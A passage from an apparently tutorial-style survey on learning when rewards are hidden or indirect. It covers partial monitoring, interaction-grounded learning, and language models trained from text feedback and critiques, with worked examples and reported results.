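The loss from pulling left minus the loss from pulling right is −1 for the first outcome and +1 for the second. Without the panel, no signal distinguishes the outcomes, so no function of the signals can reproduce this difference and the regret is linear. With the panel, the learner can reproduce it by setting $w_{\text{look}}$ to −1 when the panel shows "left" and +1 when it shows "right", so the game is globally observable.

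Whether it is also locally observable depends on $c$. If the right arm would give a reward with probability $p$, the expected losses are $p$ for pulling left, $1-p$ for pulling right and $c$ for looking. The two arms tie at $p = \tfrac12$, where each has an expected loss of $\tfrac12$. If $c$ is above $\tfrac12$, looking is never the best action, so the learner has to give up reward to compare the arms, and the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

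This rate comes from balancing two sources of regret. If the learner looks $n$ times, the looks add regret proportional to $n$. The comparison still has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, which can add regret of about $T/\sqrt n$ over the remaining rounds. The total is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$.

If $c$ is below $\tfrac12$, looking is the best action whenever $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$. Its neighbours are the two arms, and the panel's own signals are enough to compare looking with either arm. When looking and pulling are nearly tied, another look adds almost no regret, so the total regret falls to order $T^{1/2}$. The same rate holds at $c = \tfrac12$, because looking then ties with both arms at the border between them.

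### Interaction-grounded learning: signals with unknown meaning

A designer can write down the table for a panel, but not for a stranger's gestures or brain signals. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner without such a table. One of its examples is a smart speaker that has to learn how its owner expresses pleasure or annoyance.

In each round the learner receives a context $x$ and takes one of $K$ actions. The environment generates a reward of 0 or 1, which stays hidden, and feedback $y$, which could be an image or a recording. The learner has no table for interpreting the feedback, but Xie and colleagues make three assumptions:

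1. The feedback carries information about the reward.
2. Once the reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action.
3. Random actions earn little.

The learner fits a policy $\pi$ together with a decoder $\psi(y)$, which turns the feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It can't simply maximise the average decoded reward, because a decoder that always outputs 1 would get a perfect score. It maximises the improvement over a policy known to be bad, such as random choice:

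$$\mathcal L(\pi,\psi) = \mathbb E_{\pi}[\psi(y)] - \mathbb E_{\text{bad}}[\psi(y)]$$

By the second assumption, rewarded rounds produce the same kind of feedback under every policy, and so do unrewarded rounds. Writing $V$ for the true average reward, the objective therefore becomes

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V_{\text{bad}}\big)\,\Delta\psi, \qquad \Delta\psi = \mathbb E[\psi(y) \mid r=1] - \mathbb E[\psi(y) \mid r=0]$$

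This product is positive if the policy is better than random and the decoder is right, or if the policy is worse than random and the decoder has the two rewards reversed. We use the third assumption to tell these cases apart. Suppose there are ten actions, in each context some of them earn a reward of 1, and the decoder separates the two kinds of feedback perfectly.

| Actions that earn 1 | $V_{\text{bad}}$ | Score of the best policy with the right decoder | Score of the worst policy with the reversed decoder |
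|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When one action in ten is good, the learner easily picks out the right decoder. When seven are good, it chooses a policy that always fails and estimates that this policy earns a perfect reward. Random pulls earn 0.5 on both versions of the red and green machine, so it belongs in the middle row and this method can't solve it either.

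A designer who doubts the third assumption can check some true rewards. If the decoder separates the feedback perfectly, a single check shows whether its output is reversed.

### Why clustering is not enough

Xie and colleagues prove that an agent cannot, in general, identify the reward by sorting the feedback from random actions into two clusters and choosing the rarer one. This seemingly simpler method does work if the feedback falls into two obvious groups.

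The experiment uses images of handwritten digits. The context is an image, the action is a guess at its digit, and the feedback is another image. There are ten environments, one per digit. In environment 3, for example, a correct guess produces an image of a 3, and a wrong guess produces an image of any other digit at random. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often as feedback in every environment, and a clustering method has to treat the environments alike.

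The objective $\mathcal L$ also uses the contexts and actions. The learner finds the reward by looking for feedback that a policy can make much more common. In environment 3, a policy that always guesses correctly raises the frequency of 3s from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.9, while no policy can raise the frequency of any other digit above $1/9$, a gain of about 0.01.

### The algorithm and its first test

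Xie and colleagues call their algorithm E2G. It repeats three steps:

1. The learner takes one random action and records the context, action and feedback.
2. It fits the policy and decoder to all the random actions so far, by maximising $\mathbb E[K\psi(y)\pi(a \mid x)] - \mathbb E[\psi(y)]$. The factor $K$ corrects for the fact that each action had only a $1/K$ chance of being tried.
3. It runs the fitted policy for a number of rounds that grows as the random data accumulate.

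The learner has to delay the third step because, with little data, the reversed solution can score higher by chance. The initial period of random actions lasts about $2K^2/\eta^2$ rounds, where $\eta$ is the margin by which the right solution beats the largest score a reversed one could get. This is about 310 rounds in the first row of the table, where $\eta$ is 0.8, and would be 20,000 if $\eta$ were 0.1. After that, the regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in a game that is only globally observable. The reason is similar, since the learner has to keep taking random actions to get its data, and these add regret.

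In the test, a correct guess at a digit produced an image of a 1 and a wrong guess produced an image of a 0. The learner had 60,000 random guesses and never received a reward or a label. Its policy averaged 82.2% accuracy over 16 runs. A bandit learner that received the true rewards reached 85.6%, and a learner trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%. The 3.4-point gap between the first two is smaller than the standard deviation of either, so hiding the reward lowered accuracy only slightly here.

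Training often got stuck in the reversed solution, even though that solution scores lower. Xie and colleagues restarted training when the score stayed low. They also flipped the decoder whenever it labelled more than half of the feedback from random actions as rewarded. The second fix applies the third assumption directly, and it would flip a correct decoder wherever random actions usually succeed.

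The test was also close to ideal for the method. The feedback was unambiguous and depended only on the reward, and nine of the ten guesses were wrong. Later work relaxes these conditions.

### Noisy feedback

A noisy signal can still carry the reward. If a light indicates the reward correctly 80% of the time, the best decoder has $\Delta\psi = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. With one good action in ten, the right solution scores 0.54 instead of 0.9. This is still the highest score, but the learner needs more data.

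Noise is a bigger problem when it depends on the context or action, because this violates the second assumption. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, train the decoder to make the assumption hold as nearly as possible. With $R_\psi$ for the decoded reward, they minimise

$$I(Y; X, A \mid R_\psi) - \beta\, I(X, A; R_\psi)$$

The first term is the information that the feedback $Y$ still carries about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. It is zero if the assumption holds. On its own, this term can make the decoder fit noise in the feedback. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, favours decoded rewards that depend on the context and action. Hu and colleagues report better results than the original method when feedback is noisy.

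This objective can separate the two kinds of feedback, but the learner still needs something like the third assumption to determine which kind is good, because mutual information stays the same if we swap the labels 0 and 1.

### Feedback that also depends on the action

The 2022 paper deals with feedback that contains information about the action. For example, a computer might guess which number a person is imagining, display the guess, and record the person's brain activity. The recording reflects both the number on the screen and the person's judgement of whether the guess is right.

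The original method breaks down in such cases. Xie and colleagues give an example with ten contexts and ten actions, where the action earns 1 if it matches the context. The feedback is the number of the action, plus 1 if the action was right, and a result of 10 or 11 wraps round to 0 or 1. A perfect policy produces every feedback value equally often, just as random actions do, so it scores 0 with any decoder. A policy that always picks action 1 produces a feedback of 1 in nine contexts out of ten. If the decoder counts 1 as a reward, this policy scores $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, although it is wrong 90% of the time. (The paper pairs it with a decoder that counts 2 as the reward and gives a score of 0.9. That pair actually scores 0, but the conclusion stands.)

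Their solution is to learn a separate decoder for each action. Considering only the rounds with action $a$, the learner fits a reward predictor $f_a(x)$ and a decoder $\psi_a(y)$ to maximise

$$\mathbb E[f_a(x)\,\psi_a(y)] - \mathbb E[f_a(x)]\;\mathbb E[\psi_a(y)]$$

This is the covariance of the two. With the action fixed, the context and feedback are related only through the reward, so the strongest link between them reveals the reward. In the example, action 3 produces feedback of 3 or 4, and a 4 appears only in context 3. The learner then has to determine which feedback indicates a reward for each action. With the prior knowledge that action 3 is wrong in most contexts, it can infer that the rarer feedback, 4, indicates a reward.

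The method weakens the second assumption but requires stronger versions of the other two. For every action, the designer must know whether a baseline policy is usually right or usually wrong to choose it. The reward for each action must also vary with the context. If an action always earns the same reward, there is no link between context and feedback to find.

Xie and colleagues tested it on public classification datasets, with the action and the reward given as two numbers in the feedback. The learner didn't know which number was which or what the values meant. The table gives the accuracy of the trained policies. Its last row is a simulated version of the number-guessing task with three possible numbers and 1% noise.

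| Test | True rewards | Original method | Separate decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 datasets with at least three classes | 58.0% | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples | 58.4% | 11.9% | 50.1% |
| Simulated brain signals | not reported | 32.6% | 89.1% |

On the datasets, the original method did worse than a policy that always chose the same action and was right about a quarter of the time. Separate decoders need a lot of data because each learns from only a fraction of the rounds. They came much closer to the learner with true rewards on the large datasets. In the brain simulation, their accuracy fell to 64.3% with 10% noise, while the original method stayed at chance. The simulator used recordings of real brains, but no person took part in the experiment.

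### Users who signal in different ways

People also differ in how they express the same reaction. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another in which older users clicked over three times as often as younger ones. A recommender that treats every click as the same reward will get some users' preferences wrong.

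Maghakian and colleagues let the feedback depend on the user, who is part of the context, but assume that each user reacts in the same way to everything they like. The learner uses the user and the feedback to guess which item it showed. Suppose it shows one of ten items at random, and the user likes exactly one of them. One user laughs at the good item and sighs at the rest, while another does the opposite. If the first user laughs, the good item has probability 1; if they sigh, each of the other nine has probability $1/9$. For the second user, these probabilities are swapped. The learner can therefore identify the reward for both users without knowing what a laugh means.

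Their rule is to infer a reward whenever the feedback more than doubles the probability of the item shown:

$$P(a \mid x, y) > 2\,P(a \mid x)$$

Here the threshold is 0.2. If more than half of a user's rounds are unrewarded, an unrewarded round can't cross it, because ruling out less than half of the cases can at most double the probability of what remains. In practice, the learner has to estimate these probabilities from repeated interactions with the same user or similar ones. In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users gave the words opposite meanings, and the learner grouped both the users and the words correctly.

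The third assumption caused a problem on data from a live recommendation system, where the method sometimes maximised feedback that was obviously negative. Users ignore most items, so strong dislike is as rare as strong approval, and a learner that looks for rare feedback can't tell them apart. Maghakian and colleagues therefore use three rewards, −1, 0 and 1, and the designer supplies a function that recognises some feedback as definitely negative, so part of the feedback's meaning must again be specified by hand.

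Their method had no guarantee. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proved the first, a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$, in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. It requires that, in every context, the average rewards of the $K$ actions add up to at most $\alpha < K/2$, and that at least one action has an average reward of at least $\theta > \alpha/(K-\alpha)$.

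They also replace the sharp threshold with a ramp, because a small error in the estimated probability could otherwise change the decoded reward from 1 to 0. With ten items, one of them good, the threshold would be 1, so an estimate of 0.95 would give a reward of 0. The ramp rises from 0 at a probability of 0.56 to 1 at a probability of 1, so an estimate of 0.95 gives a reward of 0.89. When the probabilities are exact, the decoded reward never exceeds the true one and equals it for the best action, so the best policy stays the same.

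Zhang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. After a correct guess, the learner saw an image of the digit one above the context digit, and after a wrong guess, the digit one below. An image of a 5 therefore meant success if the context was a 4 and failure if it was a 6. Their better algorithm reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with a sharp threshold. Each figure averages four runs with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, so this is weak evidence that the ramp matters in practice, although they call the improvement clear.

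All these methods for individual users assume that the context and feedback together determine the reward. This assumption often fails when users don't react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies signals such as users copying a chatbot's answer, and treats a copy as depending on both whether the user likes the answer and whether the user reacts at all. Suppose users like 80% of the answers in casual conversation but copy only 10% of those they like, while they like 50% of the answers to factual questions and copy 40% of those. The copying rates are 8% and 20%, so a learner that counts silence as dislike would wrongly rank the factual answers higher. The learner has to estimate how often users react before it can interpret their silence.

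### Feedback after several steps

The methods so far treat each round as separate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend them to episodes of several steps, with one hidden reward and one piece of feedback at the end. They assume that the feedback depends only on the context, the final state and the reward. The learner works in four stages:

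1. For each possible final state, it learns a policy that reaches that state as often as possible. It uses a made-up reward for arriving, as in directed exploration.
2. It goes to each final state that it can reach often enough, takes a random last action, and learns to guess the action from the feedback.
3. It turns these guesses into estimated rewards with a ramp.
4. It uses the estimated rewards to train a policy for the whole episode.

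The second stage fails in a final state where every action has the same average reward $c$, because the feedback there carries no information about the action. The designer therefore has to supply $c$. Suppose one route leads to a state where the best action earns 0.6 on average, and another leads to a state where every action earns $c$ on average. In the second state, users smile 80% of the time and frown otherwise. If a smile means a reward, $c$ is 0.8 and the second route is better. If a frown means a reward, $c$ is 0.2 and the first route is better. The observations are the same in both cases, as they were with the two machines. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers can often set $c$, for example by giving a reward of 0 to a chatbot that ends up saying "I don't know".

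Their guarantee is weaker than the one for single rounds. The regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 at a million episodes, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$. It is an open question whether this rate is the best possible.

In a simulated task with three steps and five actions, the feedback was the reward itself in 70% of episodes and its opposite in the rest, depending on the context. After 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the average reward was close to 0.7, compared with a best possible average of 0.729. In a second test, built from about 3,700 restaurant and film booking dialogues, the learner chose a clarifying question and then a booking, and reached an average reward of 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong options, such as bookings with inaccurate details, so the task may be easier than handling real customers.

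Zhang and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Xu and colleagues on natural-language feedback, which guarantees low regret if the learner can reliably verify the signal. All the guarantees in this line of work depend on knowledge from outside the data, whether it is a verifier, a known value of $c$ or the assumption that random actions usually fail.

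## Language models that get text feedback in place of a score

With the red and green lights, the learner failed because it didn't know which colour meant a reward. If the machine had printed "You have been paid", a learner that reads English would have needed only one pull. Large language models can interpret such feedback because they first learn to predict the next word in huge collections of writing, but most of their reinforcement learning still uses a numerical score.

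### How the score reaches the model

A language model's policy takes in a prompt $x$ and the text it has generated so far. Its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). When the answer is complete, a grader gives it a single number as a score. For chat, the grader is usually a reward model trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. For maths and code, it is often a program that checks the result or runs tests. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes training on these scores as the most extensively studied approach.

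GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and compares their scores. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the weight of answer $i$ as its score minus the group's average. Leaving out some refinements, the update is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_i \sum_t A_i\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}; \theta)$$

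where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose two of eight answers pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so every token of a passing answer gets a weight of 0.75 and every token of a failing answer gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the learner gets nothing from the question.

This is REINFORCE with a baseline, so training uses the score to update the weights, but the policy does not receive it as input. Leaving it out does no harm when the model gives one answer and stops, because the score arrives after the last token, when the model has no choices left to make.

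### When the context reveals the score

A language-model agent that works in several steps has later choices to make. Its context window holds the history, including its actions, tool outputs and any user replies. This history can carry the reward implicitly.

Suppose a programming agent gets a reward of 1 if its code passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise, but it can run only five of the tests before it submits. If any of the five fails, the agent can infer that submitting that code would earn 0. If all five pass, the reward is still uncertain, because the code could fail one of the other tests. The test output also shows which input caused a failure, which the score doesn't.

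Other environments reveal much less about the reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web form that appears to go through, but the site doesn't show whether the agent filled in each field correctly. Neither the policy nor a learner that receives only the web pages can work out the reward from the confirmation page.

### Writing the score into the context

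A designer can also put the numerical reward in the model's context. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reward Is Enough* without changing the model's weights. The model attempts a task, and the program adds the attempt to the context with the word "Reward" and a number. It then prompts the model again with all the earlier attempts and their rewards. The prompts alternate between asking for a different answer and asking for the best answer based on the attempts so far. This resembles recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, except that nobody trained the model specifically for this procedure.

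One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, the method had solved 90%. Fifty independent attempts per problem solved 49%, and two methods in which the model criticises its own work in words solved 44% and 47%. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so they don't measure the accuracy of the final attempt.

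In this test, GPT-4.1 produced its own rewards by rating each intermediate step from 0 to 3, so in principle it could have worked out everything they contained from the attempts. As with past rewards in the Walker task, the redundant rewards may have made the relevant information easier to use. Performance dropped when Song and colleagues replaced the rewards with zeros, so the gain didn't come only from having more attempts in the context.

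Another test used rewards that did carry new information. The model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and the reward measured how much of each real abstract's wording it reproduced. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while the scores from independent attempts and verbal self-criticism soon levelled off.

Putting rewards in the context did not always work best. On the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode solved 80.0% of the problems with rewards in the context and 83.3% with one of the self-criticism methods. The study compares ways of prompting a fixed model, so it doesn't show that rewards in the context can replace training on them.

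Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a context containing attempts and their scores, and examined its attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier text to use. They found that 29% of the heads they examined gave significantly more or less weight to an attempt depending on its reward, while about 5% would do so by chance. This correlation doesn't establish that those heads caused the improvement.

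*The Value Axis* (2026) uses 300 scripted conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as "include a metaphor", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. At a random point, the scripted model starts getting every paragraph right. The researchers compare a model's internal activity before and after this point to find a direction that represents how well things are going. Because the conversations are scripted, they can't show whether a model would have discovered the criterion from the scores.

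### Learning from Language Feedback

Text feedback can carry more information than a score. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) analyze mathematically how much this helps. In each round, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and receives text feedback $O_t$. It also earns a reward $r^*(A_t)$, between 0 and 1, that it does not observe.

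The agent considers a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis $\eta$ is a text description of the task that is complete enough to determine both the rewards and the feedback. For a film recommender, one might be "the user enjoys recent fantasy films". Xu and colleagues make three main assumptions, and they also take it that the set of hypotheses includes the true one:

1. For any hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward $r_\eta(a)$ that each action would earn if the hypothesis were true.
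2. The agent has a verifier, a function $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ that is 0 if the feedback fits the hypothesis and positive, up to 1, if it doesn't.
3. The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The verifier rules out hypotheses that the feedback contradicts, but it does not certify that the remaining ones are true. Suppose the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent bets on heads and the feedback is "match", the verifier rules out the first hypothesis and keeps the other two, since both allow heads.

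With the coloured-light machines, every light is consistent with both hypotheses about which colour pays, so the verifier couldn't eliminate either. The message "You have been paid" immediately contradicts one of them, if the verifier can read it. Assuming a working verifier therefore supplies the prior knowledge that interaction-grounded learning gets from assumptions about how often random actions succeed.

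### How much faster words can be

Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard a task is to learn from its feedback. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. A reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit that feedback about equally well but predict noticeably different rewards for the action. If the dimension is small, the agent can learn the rewards from a few pieces of feedback.

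Their main example is a reasoning problem with $L$ steps and $S$ candidates for each step. Exactly one sequence is correct, and only that sequence has a latent reward of 1. With $S = 10$ and $L = 5$, there are 100,000 possible answers. The third column ignores constants, while the fourth gives the exact number of attempts a systematic learner needs in the worst case.

| Feedback after each attempt | Dimension | $S=10$, $L=5$ | Most attempts needed | Information in the first reply (bits) |
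|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| The first wrong step | $S \times L$ | 50 | 46 | 0.52 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 5 | 6 | 3.7 |
| The full solution | constant | constant | 2 | 16.6 |

With only the reward, the learner has to try answers one by one. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, each failure rules out one candidate for that step. With five steps and nine wrong candidates for each, the learner fails at most 45 times before finding the right answer. If the feedback also corrects the wrong step, the learner fails at most once per step, or five times in total.

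If all 100,000 answers are equally likely at the start, as assumed in the last column, finding the right one takes $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. The first guess is almost certain to be marked "wrong", so the score carries very little information.

Xu and colleagues also prove that text feedback is no harder to learn from than the reward by this measure, as long as the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Feedback such as "Thanks, I'll look at it later" wouldn't meet this condition, because it contains no information about the reward.

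### HELiX

The algorithm HELiX (hypothesis elimination using language-informed exploration) repeats these steps:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average verifier loss is close to the lowest so far.
2. It checks whether some action is the best one under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it.

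In the game Battleship, suppose one hypothesis puts a ship on squares B2 to B4 and another puts it on B3 to D3. If all hits are equally good, firing at B3 is best under both hypotheses, so the agent doesn't need to find out which is true.

Ignoring logarithmic factors in $T$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most of the order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\ln N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt d$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ noticeably and $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension. The number of hypotheses matters little, since a million of them contribute a factor of only about 1.9. The first factor is the same as for interaction-grounded learning over several steps. If the verifier's loss has a suitable form, such as a squared error, it falls to $T^{1/2}$, as in a locally observable game.

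The dimension $d$ can overstate a task's difficulty. When feedback names the best action but gives no information about the rewards of other actions, $d$ can be infinite even though the task is trivial. HELiX handles this case in its second step, because the same action is best under every remaining hypothesis.

HELiX fails on some tasks that a learner could solve. Suppose that on the two-armed machine with the panel, the same arm gives the reward in every round. One look at the panel would show which arm it is, but HELiX would never look, because under either hypothesis pulling one of the arms earns more than looking. Optimism fails in the same way in the corridor with the monitoring button. The regret bound doesn't rule out this failure, since $d$ is infinite when feedback on an action never reveals that action's own reward.

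Xu and colleagues build HELiX from a language model by prompting it for several lines of reasoning that fit the feedback so far and treating each as a hypothesis. The model proposes the best action for each hypothesis, then scores every action under every hypothesis. If an action scores highest under all the hypotheses, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest single score.

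They tested HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It collected more reward than an agent that generated one line of reasoning and one action per turn, and the advantage was large in Minesweeper, where the player has to gather information. HELiX also beat a version of itself that left out the second step. But it uses far more computation per move than the simple agent (with five hypotheses, it needs 25 scores before it acts), so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

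The practical version also has no separate verifier. Xu and colleagues instead rely on the model to generate only hypotheses that fit the feedback. They acknowledge that models may fail to propose varied and faithful hypotheses, choose the best action or score actions fairly. The third assumption is just as demanding when the feedback comes from people. If a polite user writes "perfect" after poor answers and the verifier interprets the word literally, it will treat the feedback as evidence against the true hypothesis.

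### Training on error messages

HELiX leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hübotter and colleagues use text feedback to update them. After the model (the "student") answers a question, they put the feedback $f$ in the context and use the same model as a "self-teacher". The self-teacher doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates the probability of each token in the old one, and each possible token $\hat y_t$ gets its own weight:

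$$A_t(\hat y_t) = \ln \frac{\pi(\hat y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in context, the model gives a lower probability to the part of the code that includes $n$. If a token's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight would be $\ln(1/9) \approx -2.2$. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get a weight near zero, whereas GRPO would give every token of the failed answer the same negative weight.

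An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method reached 48.8% accuracy on 131 competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% when trained with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Feedback during training came from a random half of the tests used for the final score, so neither figure measures performance on entirely unseen tests, but the comparison between the two methods is still fair.

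They also varied what the self-teacher received. These results come from somewhat shorter training runs.

| Feedback in the self-teacher's context | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Output such as error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct answer by the same model, if it had found one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO's 41.2%. The gain came from combining error messages with correct answers, which the learner can select only if it knows which answers passed. The method therefore still needs the score but uses it differently.

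Text feedback is most useful when every score is zero. On problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, GRPO gets no training signal until the first success, but each failure still produces an error message. Training on these messages let the model find solutions in about a third as many attempts as independent sampling needed.

The method's performance depends on how well the model can use feedback. It did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 model, and worse with an older model of 1.5 billion parameters. Mixing in the GRPO weights helped that Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

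### Training with comments that stop later

Programmers can often run tests after deployment as well as during training, but users want a good first answer without having to criticise it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive critiques during training but not in use. During training, the model writes an answer $y_0$ to a prompt $x_0$, receives a critique from a judge model and writes a revised answer $y_1$.

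Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the revised answers but hardly changed the first ones. The policy had learned to respond to an input that it would later lack, like a robot trained with a dock meter. To avoid this, Song and colleagues train the model to produce the revised answer from the original prompt alone:

$$\big(R(x_0, y_1) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_1 \mid x_0; \theta)$$

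Here $R$ is the score and $b$ is the baseline. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and the critiques lead to eight correct revisions. If $b$ is the average score of the revisions, each weight is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the model learns nothing from them. If $b$ is the average score of the first answers, each weight is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. They therefore use the first answers' average as the baseline, so the updates continue until those answers are also right.

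The update is biased because the model wrote the revision with the critique in its context, while the formula is for text written without the critique. An exact correction would multiply probability ratios over all the tokens, which makes it extremely noisy for long answers. Song and colleagues found that leaving the bias uncorrected worked better.

The second method trains the model to predict the critique. This resembles training a memory to predict rewards, but a critique contains much more detail than a reward. After training, the model can also critique and revise its own answers without outside feedback. Both methods still use the score, but they outperform training on the score alone in reasoning puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

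Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, remove the number altogether. They collect answers $o$ with the feedback $c$ that each received, and train the model to reproduce the answer given the prompt and the feedback. By Bayes' rule, the trained policy approximates

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, o)$$

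where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. In use, someone puts the desired feedback in the prompt, such as "correct and efficient".

Suppose the original model gives a good answer 20% of the time, and reviewers write "correct and efficient" about 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If the model receives this comment as input, the probability of a good answer rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

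A second stage generates new answers with the desired feedback in the prompt, collects reviews of them and trains the model again. In this example, one such round would raise the probability to about 0.95. Luo and colleagues report that the method matched or beat GRPO in pilot experiments. The method needs no score, but someone still has to choose which feedback to ask for, and that choice defines what counts as good.

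### Learning to use a teacher's comments

If the policy will receive comments after deployment, the designer can instead train it to use them better. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) turns maths problems into conversations between a student model and a teacher model. The teacher has private information, such as the correct answer. The student receives only the conversation, so the teacher's information is the hidden state of a POMDP.

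The learner assigns a reward of 1 if the student reaches a correct solution within four turns, with a discount factor of 0.7 per turn, and 0 otherwise. The student never receives the reward as input, so it has to learn what the teacher's comments imply about its next attempt, just as a policy on the two-armed machine learns to use the lamp. The learner uses GRPO, treating each whole conversation as it would normally treat a single answer.

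In the main experiment, the 12-billion-parameter student trained on 2,000 problems. On new problems, it kept improving for up to ten turns, although its training conversations had stopped at four. A model trained on single answers did about as well on the first turn but fell behind in later turns, even when it trained on four times as many answers per question to match the amount of training. Training on maths conversations also helped the model use comments about code, and training on code conversations helped it use comments about maths.

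Cook and colleagues then used a benchmark in which a simulated user reveals the problem piece by piece. These are the percentages of maths problems solved:

| Training | Full problem at the start | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Supervised training on successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
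| Reinforcement learning on conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Training on the score for single answers gave the best result in the first column but barely improved the second. Training on the conversations improved both, though the model was still far less accurate when it received the problem in pieces.

The student rarely asked questions at first because the reward doesn't directly encourage them. Cook and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning, inserting useful questions after wrong answers in the training conversations. On the problems given in pieces, the resulting model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask for clarification.

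The teachers and users in these experiments were all language models, and the answers were easy to check. Real users may leave without replying, and the learner then has to interpret their silence.

### Learning from the consequences of actions

An agent on the web may get neither a score nor a comment, but it sees what happens after each click. Zhang and colleagues train agents on these consequences, which they call early experience. At each state $s$ in a set of expert demonstrations, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, tries each one and records the next state $s'$. For instance, trying to book a flight with an invalid date produces an error message.

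They use this data in two ways. The first, implicit world modelling, trains the language model to predict the next state, by minimising

$$-\sum \ln p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

and then trains it to imitate the expert. In the second, self-reflection, the model compares the outcome of its own action with that of the expert's action $a^*$ and writes an explanation $c$ of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action:

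$$-\sum \ln p_\theta(c, a^* \mid s)$$

A model can't learn which consequences are good just by predicting them. It could predict every light on the red and green machine without knowing which colour signals reward. Both methods get this knowledge from the demonstrations, because they treat the expert's actions as the right ones.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

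| Benchmark | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service tools) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions that need searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
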